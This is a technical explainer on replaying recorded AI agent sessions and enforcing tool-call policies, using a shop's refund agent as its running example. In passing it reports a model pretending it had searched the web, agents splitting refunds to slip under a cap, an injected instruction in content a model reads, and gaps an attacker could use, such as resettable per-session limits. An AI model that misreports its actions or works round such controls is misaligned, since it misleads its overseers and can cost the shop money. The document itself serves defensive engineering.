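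Recorders for agents usually work at a coarser level. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, presents agrepl, which places a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy saves every exchange, and during replay it supplies the saved responses while the agent has no outbound network access. agrepl reproduced the recorded run in all 250 replays, though these covered only five workloads. The median step took 98.3% less time because the agent didn't have to wait for a model or a remote server.

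Docker's tool for running agents, cagent, saves exchanges with the model's provider in a text file called a cassette. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) explains that a developer records with the option `--record` and replays with `--fake`. Docker doesn't describe storing tool results separately, so anyone replaying the shop's agent this way should first point `issue_refund` at a test service.

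Docker also suggests recording one session with an expensive model and testing a hundred agent configurations against it. This can show whether the surrounding software still works, but not how the model would respond to new instructions, because the stored responses were generated from the old ones. Docker tells developers to record again when the instructions change significantly.

### Four conditions for a faithful replay

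Luan and colleagues state what has to be true for a replay to reconstruct the original session. Their conditions are written for teams of agents, but they apply to a single agent as well:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and the configuration are the same as before.
2. The code always does the same thing when it has the same state and receives the same inputs and results.
3. The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the session's state.
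4. The replayer returns a recorded result only after checking that the new request has the expected position and content, and it separately checks each reconstructed step against the original.

The shop would break the first condition by replaying the kettle session with a newer harness, the second by choosing at random which order to look up, and the third by not recording the clock. The fourth condition applies to the replayer, and without it the other three could fail unnoticed.

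Replay is guaranteed to reproduce the messages, decisions and order of events. Memory addresses, network delays and the exact timing of threads can differ, so the guarantee is weaker than rr's. It still seems good enough for most investigations of an agent, which usually focus on what the agent read before it did something.

The guarantee also covers only the recorded results. Luan and colleagues tested 536 failed sessions by replaying each one up to the failure and then letting the models and tools run live. The replayed part was exact every time, and the same failure followed in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when they reran the whole task. The gain was modest partly because 71% of the sessions reused only two or three recorded steps. Among sessions that reused nine or more, the gain was about 26 percentage points. One session went differently because Wikipedia had answered the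 original request but later returned an error for too many requests.

A replay doesn't recreate the session's effects on outside systems either. It can return the recorded message "£60 paid", but a test copy of the payment service will have no record of that refund. If the agent then switches from replay to live calls and asks the service about the refund, the answer will contradict the replayed message. Luan and colleagues therefore require an engineer to restore the outside system to the right state before the switch if the live part depends on any earlier change.

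### Other things that people call replay

A buyer who asks whether a product supports replay may get a yes that means something else. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes an open-source recorder that has five replay modes, only two of which run any of the agent's code:

| NovaFabric mode | Does the code run again? | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| forensic | no | the record, for reading |
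| semantic | no | a text-similarity score for the recorded responses |
| exact | no | a report on whether the software environment was fixed and every model call had a seed |
| mocked | yes | the original command, run with recorded model and MCP results |
| intervention | yes | the original command, run with some model responses changed (experimental) |

The mocked mode is replay in the sense used so far. The forensic mode just reads back the log. The "exact" mode only reports whether a run meets the requirements for an exact reproduction, so its name is misleading. NovaFabric doesn't claim to reproduce the output of a hosted model.

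Reading back a log is useful, and vendors sometimes sell it as replay. NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions made* (2026) recommends NVIDIA's own OpenShell, which logs every outbound connection an agent attempts and whether policy allowed it. A user can retrieve the log after the run and look up which version of the policy was active at the time. The log would help the shop find out whether its agent had contacted an unknown server, but reading it wouldn't re-execute the agent's code.

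In *Faramesh*, "replay" means running the policy check again on stored requests, perhaps with a new policy. The shop could use this to find out whether a stricter rule would have blocked last month's refunds.

Khatchadourian uses "replay" for any repeated run under stated conditions, and separates live reruns from what he calls controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a change in the outcome could come from the agent or from the data. In a controlled replay, the experimenter holds the tools' responses fixed. The model may still run live, so the experimenter can see how much the agent varies when the tools' responses stay the same. This can't replace the recorded session, because the model can choose a different path and request a tool response that nobody recorded.

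### Matching requests to recorded results

A replayer has to match each new request to a stored result. Nakajima's ActiveGraph does this with a hash. For a model call, it hashes the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions. For a tool call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments. If a developer changes one word of the instructions, the hash changes and the old response no longer matches.

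Identical requests have the same hash, so a replayer that matches requests to recorded results by hash alone could return the wrong result. Suppose the shop's agent looks up order 4417 before and after the refund. Both calls have the same name and arguments, but the first result shows nothing refunded and the second shows £60 refunded.

Matching by position solves this, since the first lookup gets the first result and the second lookup gets the second. But matching by position alone can return the wrong record. If a new version of the harness looked up order 4471 at that point, the replayer would return the record for order 4417 and continue without flagging the mismatch.

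Luan and colleagues require both position and content to match, which is the safest choice for an investigation, but harmless changes can then stop a replay. For example, suppose an agent looks up two orders at once. Their system doesn't control the scheduler, so the second request could arrive first during replay, and the system would treat the swap as a mismatch.

Some differences in content are also meaningless. OpenAI's interface generates a random ID for each tool call, and Docker's cagent normalises these IDs before comparing requests, since otherwise no replay would get past the first tool call. Khatchadourian says that the order of fields in a message may not matter either, but that a changed account number usually does. Mudasiru's agrepl separates meaningful differences in web headers from noise. Whoever writes these rules has to be careful, because a replayer that ignored amounts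 would treat a £600 refund and a £60 refund as the same request.

### When a request has no recorded answer

Suppose the shop updates its harness to call a new tool, `list_refunds`, before every refund. A replay of the kettle session will reach a call that the original session never made. The replayer could stop, or it could send the call to the real service.

Sending it to the real service can distort the replay, even though the tool only reads. The response will show the £60 refund that the original session went on to make, so the harness will treat the customer as already refunded and block a payment it would have made on the day. The engineer might then report that the new version wrongly refuses refunds.

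Stopping at a mismatch is therefore the better default. Luan and colleagues' replayer stops at the first mismatch and reports it, without searching later in the log for a match. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric does the same in its mocked mode, and also reports a failure if a recorded response is left unused at the end. That check matters because a new version of the harness might skip a step, such as the order lookup, without making any new request.

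Nakajima's ActiveGraph has a strict mode, which raises an error at the first event that differs from the record, and a permissive mode, which is the default for loading a run. In permissive mode, a request whose hash matches a recorded request gets the stored response. If a developer has edited the prompt, the changed request goes to the real model, and the runtime logs the response as a new event in a new run. This is convenient for development but would be a poor way to investigate an incident, because the result mixes recorded responses with new ones.

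An engineer who wants to continue past a mismatch needs protection against real effects. NovaFabric sorts tool calls by what they can change and requires explicit permission for each kind, from reading data to writing it to acting on outside systems. It treats every unmatched MCP call as unknown, which is sensible because a tool's name doesn't show whether the tool moves money. But under its permissive option, model calls through interfaces it doesn't support go to the real provider. NovaFabric also reports network connections during a replay without blocking them, whereas agrepl cuts off the network entirely, which is safer for a session that could issue refunds.

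### Resumption in Temporal and LangGraph

Resumption finishes an interrupted session, so the agent's actions after the last recorded event are real. It often uses the same log as replay, and in some systems it begins with a replay.

In Temporal, an open-source platform for long-running programs, developers divide a program into workflow code, which determines what to do next, and activities, which do things like calling a model or paying a refund. Temporal stores the result of each completed activity. If the machine running the workflow crashes, another machine runs the workflow code from the beginning, using the stored results instead of repeating the completed activities. When the code reaches the end of the stored history, it continues live. The workflow code must therefore be deterministic, and Temporal raises an error if the code tries to run an activity that doesn't match the history,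 as may happen after a careless update.

An activity that was running when the crash happened has no stored result, so Temporal retries it by default. If that activity was the £60 refund, the shop still needs an idempotency key to avoid paying twice.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents as a graph of steps, saves snapshots of the agent's state as the session advances. After an interruption, it loads the latest snapshot and continues from there. Earlier steps don't run again, so their code doesn't have to be deterministic. But unlike a strict replay, loading a snapshot doesn't check whether the code would produce the same state again.

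If a step stops halfway, LangGraph restarts it from its first line, which can repeat actions the step has already taken. For example, a step might email a customer that a refund is awaiting approval, then pause until a member of staff approves it. When the approval arrives, the step starts over and emails the customer again. The developer can avoid this by putting the email in its own step.

LangGraph also uses "replay" to mean going back to an earlier snapshot and running the agent from there. The steps before the snapshot keep their saved results, but the later steps call the models and tools again. If the shop's staff reran the agent from just before the kettle refund, it would send the real payment service a second request for £60.

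## What can recorded sessions be used to test?

Engineers can use a recorded session to test a change to the software around the model, look for the step that led to a failure, or try out a new policy. The recorded model responses are good evidence only until the point where the change or policy would have altered the model's input. After that, they have to run the model again.

### Running new code against a recorded incident

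Suppose the shop had no policy check when the kettle customer wrote in, and the agent paid the full £600. The shop then adds a check to its refund function and wants to know whether it would have stopped the payment. A full replay can't show this because it returns the recorded result, "£600 paid", without running the refund function that now contains the check.

Chawla and Koul built Chronicle for this problem. Its main operation, cut-point replay, runs new code at some boundaries and returns recorded results at all the others. The shop would use it like this:

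1. During the original session, Chronicle labels each result it saves by function name and number, so the first two model calls are `agent[1]` and `agent[2]`.
2. After the incident, a developer adds the check to the refund function and selects that function to run live, connected to a test copy of the payment service.
3. Chronicle restarts the agent's code and supplies the recorded model responses and order record, up to the request for a £600 refund.
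4. The new refund function runs with the recorded arguments.
5. An assertion, which is a line of test code stating what must be true, passes if the function refused the payment.

The shop can then run this test after every change to its code without paying for any model calls. But the test can't use the rest of the recording, because the model's next recorded response followed a successful payment and would make no sense after a refusal. In their main tests, Chawla and Koul also make a live model call after the tool runs.

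Chronicle was tested on six incidents, in each of which an agent called a model, then a tool, then the model again. In one, a customer wanted to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the tool treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. For all six incidents, the cut-point test failed on the faulty tool and passed on both the corrected tool and a harmlessly reworded version. A test that returned recorded results at every boundary failed all three versions, because it never ran the tool.

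Full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. Recording adds 23 microseconds per crossing, which caused no detectable slowdown in 100 timed calls to a small local model, each taking about three seconds.

Chronicle raises an error if the new code calls a replayed function more or fewer times than the original did. It doesn't check the sequence of calls to different functions, so it could miss a harness that paid the customer before looking up the order.

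### Faults that one recording can't reveal

Chawla and Koul also checked whether their tests would catch faults other than the original ones. They made 192 mutants, which are copies of the corrected tools with one small change each, such as a different constant or > replaced by ≥. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the corrected tool. The cut-point tests killed 51 mutants, while the tests that returned recorded results everywhere killed none.

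Tests built from these recordings could not have detected 110 of the 141 surviving mutants, because each recording contains only one input to the tool. Some of these mutants changed code that the input never reached, and others changed the check without changing its decision on that input.

For example, the shop's check might refuse a refund if the amount requested is greater than (>) the amount paid. A mutant that replaces > with ≥ behaves differently only when a customer asks for exactly what they paid, because it refuses a legitimate full refund. Both versions refuse a £600 request for a £60 kettle, so the shop needs a recording that includes a full refund to catch this fault.

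The other 31 surviving mutants still blocked the unsafe action but changed details that the assertions were written to ignore, such as a status label. The tests therefore killed 62% of the 82 mutants that changed the tool's behaviour on the recorded input.

The study validates the mechanism, but it doesn't measure how well Chronicle would work in production. The six agents used simulated models that always gave the same responses. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and assertions together, so six successes out of six are not surprising. None of the agents had loops or retries, which make real sessions harder to replay. A company can't tell from these results how many of its incidents it could turn into tests.

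### Finding the step that led to a failure

An engineer has to know which step to fix, but asking a model to find it by reading the log is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* cites a benchmark on which the best methods identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

The paper's own method changes one step of a recorded session and lets the agent continue from there. An engineer can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model. The engineer can also redraw a step by asking the same model to make the same decision again. To estimate a step's effect, the system keeps the earlier steps as recorded, redraws the step and runs the agent to the end, repeating this many times. It then compares how often these runs end badly with the outcome of the recorded session.

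Suppose the kettle agent asks for too large a refund in 30% of runs, and the recorded session is one of them. With enough repetitions, the results would look like this:

| Step redrawn | Runs with too large a request | Change from the recorded session |
|---|---|---|
| order lookup | 30% | −70 points |
| refund request | 30% | −70 points |
| closing email | 100% | none |

The order lookup did no harm, but it seems as much to blame as the refund request because redrawing it also redraws everything after it, including the refund request. The system therefore picks the latest step with a statistically clear effect, which here is the refund request. The agent's later email came too late to change the outcome.

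Some sessions fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. If an engineer redraws one step and leaves the other wrong, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. The drops for the two steps add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

To divide the 0.91 fairly, *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values, a method from game theory. It starts with both steps redrawn, restores the recorded mistakes one at a time, and averages each step's contribution over the possible orders. A mistake restored first raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, and a mistake restored second raises it from 0.3 to 1. Each step's share is therefore

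(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

In a simulation of this case, *Causal Agent Replay* estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and the share of an irrelevant third step at about zero. The shares added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. In another simulation, the method correctly identified the only decisive step out of three. Testing against known answers is a good check, but the causes in these simulations were planted and the demonstrations with agents use mock tools, so the method's accuracy on real failures is unknown.

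### Repairing a failure or getting lucky

An agent that succeeds on a second attempt may have avoided its earlier mistake by chance. Luan and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying six repair methods on their 536 failed sessions:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| run the whole task again | 3 | 6.90% |
| have the agents reflect on their answer, then run again | 3 | 4.29% |
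| have a critic model review the answer, then run again | 3 | 3.73% |
| replay to a random step, then continue live | 1 | 3.73% |
| replay to the last step, then continue live | 1 | 1.31% |
| replay to a suspicious step, add an instruction, then continue live | 1 | 20.15% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again, and trying again could also do harm. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 sessions that had succeeded, 39 of them failed at least once.

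Even an accepted answer didn't always mean the agents had fixed the problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages the agents extracted didn't contain the data. On a rerun, the agents answered 30%, which was correct, but acknowledged relying on general historical patterns.

The most successful method looks for four symptoms: breaking one of the task's constraints, repeating actions without progress, leaving an error unresolved, and acting inconsistently with the plan. When fixed rules and a judge model find a suspicious step, the system replays the session up to that step, adds an instruction suited to the symptom and continues live. Replay alone can't explain the improvement, because replaying to a random step repaired few sessions. But Luan and colleagues tested the choice of step and the added instruction together, so we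 don't know which matters more. They also used only one model, and the method left about four in five failures unrepaired.

*DoVer* (2025) tested suspected causes by intervening in sessions, but found that adding the necessary checkpoints to existing agent systems took considerable engineering work.

### Trying a new policy on old sessions

A policy in code is easier to test than a model because the shop can rerun the check on stored requests without the agent, as *Faramesh* proposes. The shop needs the inputs as they were when each request was made, such as the amount already refunded on the order. If a new rule depends on information the old one didn't use, such as the customer's earlier claims, the shop has to reconstruct that information for each session.

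Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, ran a policy over 1,390 recorded customer-service sessions in which the agents had worked without one. They found at least 33 data-changing calls, across 28 sessions, that the policy forbids. They also replayed the sessions in which the policy had been active and got the same decision in all 7,720 cases. This is a sensible check before trying a new policy, because if the old policy gives different decisions on the stored inputs, something is missing from the record.

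Suppose the shop has 1,000 recorded sessions with one refund each, and staff have found that 50 of the refunds were wrong. The shop tries a new cap on these sessions:

| | Wrong refunds | Correct refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied by the new cap | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Allowed by the new cap | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of denied refunds that were wrong, is 30/40, or 75%. Recall, the share of wrong refunds that the cap denied, is 30/50, or 60%. The shop can calculate both for several caps before choosing one. A lower cap would usually deny more wrong refunds but also more correct ones.

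The figures depend on how well the staff reviewed the sessions. If they missed ten wrong refunds that the cap would have allowed, the true recall is 30/60, or 50%. The shop should choose the cap using one set of sessions and test it on another, since a cap chosen to fit one month's refunds will probably work less well the next month.

Old sessions also reflect the conditions under which people made their requests. In its discussion of allocating work to agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a replay omits tasks that people diverted or never submitted, and that a new policy can change future requests. For example, customers who learned about the shop's cap might start claiming amounts just below it.

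### What happens after a denial

The 75% and 60% figures apply only to the first denial in each session. In the original session, the refund went through and the agent continued on that basis, so the recording doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a denial.

The agent might have asked for a smaller refund, passed the case to staff or given up. It might also have split a £150 refund into two of £75 to stay under the cap. The shop therefore can't assume that the cap would have prevented all 30 wrong refunds, or that the ten customers with valid claims would have gone without their money.

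In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) had a model read content containing a malicious instruction and choose its next action. Hagverdiyev then submitted that exact request under four authorisation schemes, one with broad permissions and three limited to the task. Using the same request made the comparison of the four authorisation decisions fair. A denial changes what the model reads next, so Hagverdiyev sampled the model's next decision separately for each scheme that denied the request and left these later decisions out of the comparison.

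Models differed widely in how they behaved after a denial. Under the simplest limited scheme, Mistral 7B continued safely in 54% of cases and Qwen3 4B in all of them. A model continued safely if it took a permitted action or called no tool, whether or not it finished the task.

The wording of a denial also affects what agents do next. When Sankar and colleagues told agents only that a call had not gone through, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. When the denial also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the same model made 144 blocked calls while attempting 104 actions. Across five models, agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of denied actions with the fuller message, compared with 5.5% without it. Nobody could have predicted these figures from recordings of agents that had never received a denial.

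### Continuing live in a test environment

To find out what its agent does after a denial, the shop can replay each of the 40 affected sessions up to the refund request, return the denial and let the real model continue. It should repeat this several times per session because the model's responses vary. It also needs test copies of the tools, loaded with the right orders and refunds. Someone has to play the customer, because the recorded customer was replying to an agent that had just issued the refund.

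*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes similar simulations at Nubank, a digital bank. Tools that change data return artificial responses in the correct format, while tools that only read data may stay live. Engineers can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations have caught failed tool calls and a misconfigured model server before they affected customers. They don't test the bank's own back-end systems or any lasting effects of the agent's actions.

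OpenAI has tested how well live continuations predict a new model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had a newer model write the next response, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

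The size of the change was harder to predict. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved a fault where the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. The age of the recorded conversations mattered less.

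Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely be given access to live systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to make up the tool results for sessions of OpenAI's coding agent. A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A convincing continuation can still differ from what would really have happened, so the shop should use a real test copy of its payment service if it has one.

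### Log-only trials

The shop can also run the new policy on live requests without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this for Amazon's agent service, which evaluates the trial policy alongside the active ones but enforces only the active ones. The service also counts the requests on which the trial policy would have changed the decision.

For policies that block a request when a classifier's score is too high, AWS recommends collecting scores for days or weeks. The customer can then compare them with labelled examples and calculate precision and recall at each possible threshold. AWS treats a long run with no changed decisions as a sign that the policy won't block current traffic. But the service sometimes evaluates a trial policy only partially, so the customer should also check the separate count of incomplete evaluations.

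A log-only trial uses current requests and live data, so it avoids the problem of inputs missing from old recordings. But it still can't show how the agent would respond to a denial, because the agent never receives one. Once the sandbox results look good, the shop could enforce the cap on a small share of sessions and have staff follow up every refusal.

### Reusing successful sessions as routines

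Some developers save money by reusing recordings of successful sessions. If an agent does the same job every day, the software can repeat the recorded actions with few or no model calls. Unlike a replay for debugging, this carries out the actions for real.

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, a system that summarises recordings at several levels of detail. A detailed summary might list the exact fields to fill in on a web page, which is fast to follow but works only while the page stays the same. A general summary describes the plan and leaves a model to work out the actions. Check functions block steps that break a condition or depart from the recorded behaviour.

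The evidence for AgentRR is one case study of filling in an online form. OpenAI's computer-using agent spent about three minutes on the form without completing it. Feng and colleagues report that AgentRR filled it in quickly, but they give no time or success rate. In their example, a check function stops the agent from filling in two fields in an order that no valid recording had used, although the form would have allowed it.

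The LOOP Skill Engine uses a model only for the first run of a task. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up the weather in Beijing and adds it to a file. The engine records the tool calls, replaces the parts that vary, such as the date, with placeholders, then repeats the calls on a schedule. Each repetition took 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds when a model did the job.

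The token savings depend on how often the task runs. Wang and colleagues count 1,050 tokens for the first run and none after that, compared with 500 tokens every time for an ordinary agent. Over a month, this saves 93% for a daily task and 99.98% for one that runs every five minutes. The paper's title gives a success rate of 99%, but the tests with 100 repetitions measured whether the tools, their order and the overall structure of the output stayed the same, not whether the results were right.

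A recorded routine can go wrong when something it depends on changes. If the weather service moves to a new address, LOOP logs an error, tries the same routine again at the next scheduled time, and keeps failing until someone intervenes. If the service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, there may be no error, because LOOP doesn't check whether a tool's output still makes sense. It could record 77 degrees where it used to record 25. LOOP also preserves any flaw in the first run.

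LOOP's routines can't branch either, so they suit a daily stock report better than refunds, where the right action depends on what the customer writes. If the shop uses routines that change data, it should send their tool calls through the same policy check as the agent's, because an action allowed during recording may no longer be allowed.

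## How does a runtime decide whether an action may go ahead?

The runtime holds back a proposed call, collects the facts the policy needs, evaluates the policy and acts on the verdict. Collecting the facts is the hard part, because some of them come from the model.

### One check from start to finish

The £600 refund request in the kettle session would go through these steps:

1. The enforcement point suspends the call and freezes its arguments, so that nothing can change them between the check and the payment.
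2. The runtime looks up who the agent is acting for, what the customer paid for order 4417 and how much of that the shop has already refunded.
3. The policy engine, the program that evaluates the rules, applies them to the call and these facts.
4. Depending on the verdict, the runtime passes the call on, refuses it, changes it or asks a member of staff.
5. The recorder stores the decision before the call takes effect. If it waited until afterwards, a crash could leave a payment with no record of why the runtime allowed it.

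Asking a person only helps if that person can see what they are approving. *Trident* (2026) presents an architecture for agents that read untrusted text. Its approval screen shows the exact call and labels any part that came from an untrusted source. Each approval allows that call to run once. If a call breaks a root policy, which an administrator fixed in advance, it is blocked without anyone being asked to approve it. For example, with a root limit of £1,000, a tired employee couldn't approve £5,000 even if a customer persuaded them to.

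### Default denial and broken checks

Under default denial, the runtime refuses any action that no rule permits. The alternative is a blocklist, which allows any action that no rule forbids. If the shop adds a tool such as `issue_voucher`, an agent under a blocklist can hand out unlimited vouchers until somebody writes a rule to restrict them, while default denial prevents it from issuing any until a rule permits it.

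Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains. A mistake in a blocklist lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Similar reasoning applies when the check itself fails, for example because the order database is down. The runtime can then block the call (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). The shop should fail closed on refunds, since a late refund harms it much less than a wrong one.

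Amazon's agent service fails closed in at least two situations. Some of its rules depend on what happened earlier in a session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a request without a session ID fails if any such rule exists. If an administrator changes one of these rules during a session, the service ends the session and the agent has to start another. But the new session has an empty history, so any running total resets to zero.

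### Reporting a denial to the agent

Amazon's service returns a denial as an ordinary tool result marked as an error. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* includes an example where the reason given in the result's text is that no policy applies to the request.

When a policy check hits an error, the runtime should return a different message from the one it returns for a denial, because a retry might succeed after an error but not after a denial. Jinno saw this difference while trying a preview of the service. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, a failed evaluation returned an internal server error, whereas a denial returned an authorisation error.

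It's less clear how much of the reason to include. Sankar and colleagues found that a fuller message can reduce repeated blocked calls. But a message that mentions a £200 limit could also prompt a fraudster to ask for £199. *Trident* gives its planning model only a success or failure result, and counts even that as one bit of information that an attacker might exploit. For the shop, naming the rule without its threshold seems a reasonable compromise.

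### A refund rule in AgentCore Policy

AgentCore Policy, the policy engine in Amazon's agent service, checks tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write rules in Cedar, an open-source authorisation language that AWS developed, or in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar.

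Here is a Cedar rule that lets the shop's agent refund up to £200 for customers with verified accounts. It gives the amount in pence and shortens the gateway's name:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("account") &&
  principal.getTag("account") == "verified" &&
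  context.input.amount <= 20000
};
```

The part in round brackets identifies the user, the tool and the gateway, and the part after `when` adds conditions. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway takes the user and the account status from a signed token, the action from the tool's name, and the amount from the tool call's arguments. The £600 request fails the last condition and no other rule permits it, so the engine denies it by default.

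The token is a short piece of data that the shop's login service issues when the customer signs in. It carries a digital signature, which the gateway can verify and the model can't forge. The arguments are much less reliable, because they come from the model and may repeat whatever the customer claimed.

| Fact | Source | Can the model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| customer's identity and account status | signed token | no |
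| refund amount | tool call | yes |
| order number | tool call | yes |
| time | policy engine | no |
| sum paid | order server | no, but it can choose which order to look up |

The Cedar rule above limits the amount but doesn't check that the customer is owed it. A £150 refund for the £60 kettle would pass. To refuse it, the rule needs the amount the customer paid, but plain Cedar rules in AgentCore can't query the shop's database. They can read the token and the tool's arguments, as AWS's *Schema constraints* sets out, and they can also read the time.

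Even with access to the order database, the check would have to confirm that the order belongs to the customer named in the token. Otherwise, the model could give the order number of somebody else's £900 television, and a £600 refund would pass because it is less than the sum paid.

### Facts that are only probable

Some facts come from a classifier, such as a model that estimates whether a message is sensitive. Solko-Breslin and colleagues designed their check for this situation. The risk in their two-message example is 0.59 if the messages' sensitivity is independent, but it may not be, because both messages might mention the same project. In the worst case, the risk is the sum of the two probabilities, 0.45 and 0.25, which is 0.70.

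Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound on the risk that holds whatever the correlation is. If the bound is below the shop's threshold, so is the true risk. An exact calculation would grow exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster approximation that can only overestimate the risk. The approximation blocks some safe actions but doesn't cause any additional violations to be missed.

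The method assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier fail more often than it did in testing. This is a strong assumption for the shop, because its customers write the messages that the classifier reads.

### "Forbid wins" and hidden tools

Cedar also has `forbid` rules. If any `forbid` rule matches a request, the engine denies the request, regardless of how many `permit` rules match or what order the rules are in. The shop could forbid all refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud, and no `permit` rule added later could override that.

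HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) applies this to an insurance company. One rule permits every signed-in user to call every tool, and a second forbids policyholders from calling the tool that summarises all claims. The policy is short and easy to read, but the broad `permit` rule gives up most of the benefit of default denial, because any tool the company adds will be open to every signed-in user until a rule forbids it.

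The gateway can also hide tools. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the engine evaluates the rules with the arguments left blank. If the rules would deny every possible call to a tool, the engine leaves that tool off the list. For example, an agent serving a customer without a verified account would get a list without `issue_refund`.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that an agent can't attempt to use a tool it doesn't know exists. That's slightly too strong, since a model could guess the tool's name or read it in a customer's message, but the gateway would still deny the call. An agent can also see a tool and be denied a particular call to it, because a tool stays on the list if any possible call to it would pass. The agent will therefore see `issue_refund` even when its £600 request would be denied.

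### Finding mistakes in the rules

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so evaluation always finishes, and software can prove properties of a set of rules. The software turns each rule into a logical formula and searches for a request that satisfies it. If none exists, the rule contains a contradiction. AWS gives the example of a refund rule whose author wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule required the customer to be both a gold member and a platinum member.

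Rules can also conflict. Suppose one permits refunds below $100 for gold members, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum members. The `forbid` rule blocks every refund that the `permit` rule allowed, so gold members get no refunds. When a customer attaches rules to a gateway, AgentCore analyses the whole set and rejects it with an explanation if it finds an error like this.

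The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In another example from AWS, a rule allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except limited editions. Somebody then edits the exception so that it covers limited editions only in orders of more than 200. The edit adds a condition, so it looks stricter. Let *q* be the quantity, and let *L* mean that the product is a limited edition:

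old rule: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*

new rule: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

The new rule allows everything the old one did, plus limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, so the analysis classifies it as more permissive.

The analysis covers every possible request, whereas trying a rule on old sessions covers only the requests that customers made. But the analysis can't check whether a rule does what its author intended. If somebody types a cap of £2,000 instead of £200, the rule is still consistent, and a trial on old sessions is more likely to expose the mistake. AgentCore can also use a model to draft Cedar rules from a description in English. The analysis catches contradictions in the draft, but somebody still has to check that the rule does what they wanted.

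### Rules that need history

Cedar rules apply to each call separately, so they would not catch a second £60 refund. Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, adds conditions on what happened earlier in the session. The engine records an event when it authorises a request, another when the tool succeeds, and an error event after a denial or a failure.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a rule that lets an agent transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The shop could adapt this rule so that the order number and amount must match an earlier result from `look_up_order`. The rule would block refunds of both £600 and £150 for the kettle. If it required an exact match, it would also block a legitimate partial refund of £20.

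When a rule caps a running total, its decisions can depend on whether it counts requested or completed actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS with a cap of $5,000. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each request, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third takes the total to $6,000 and the engine denies it. However, counting requests means that a transfer that later fails still uses up some of the cap.

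One-use approvals seem to have the same weakness. The version in AWS's guide allows a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the last approval. If the shop used it for refunds above £200, two refunds requested at the same moment could both rely on one approval, because the engine would check each before the other had completed. AWS advises callers to wait for one action to finish before starting another that depends on it, but an agent following an attacker's instructions may not wait.

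Dogwood can't enforce a daily limit on everything the shop refunds. A condition can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session. The caller chooses the session ID, so the total resets whenever the caller starts a new session. AWS warns that a per-session limit won't stop a determined caller. The shop should keep the daily total and the total refunded on each order in its own database or with the payment service.

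Rules that depend on past events are also harder to analyse. According to InfoQ, the proofs available for Cedar don't work for a set of rules that includes history conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Checks can take longer as the event log grows.

### Tracking data through files with Tether

Suppose the shop lets its agent use a command line but forbids it from sending out data from the customer list. Blocking uploads of `customers.csv` isn't enough, because the agent could copy the file to `report.txt` and upload that.

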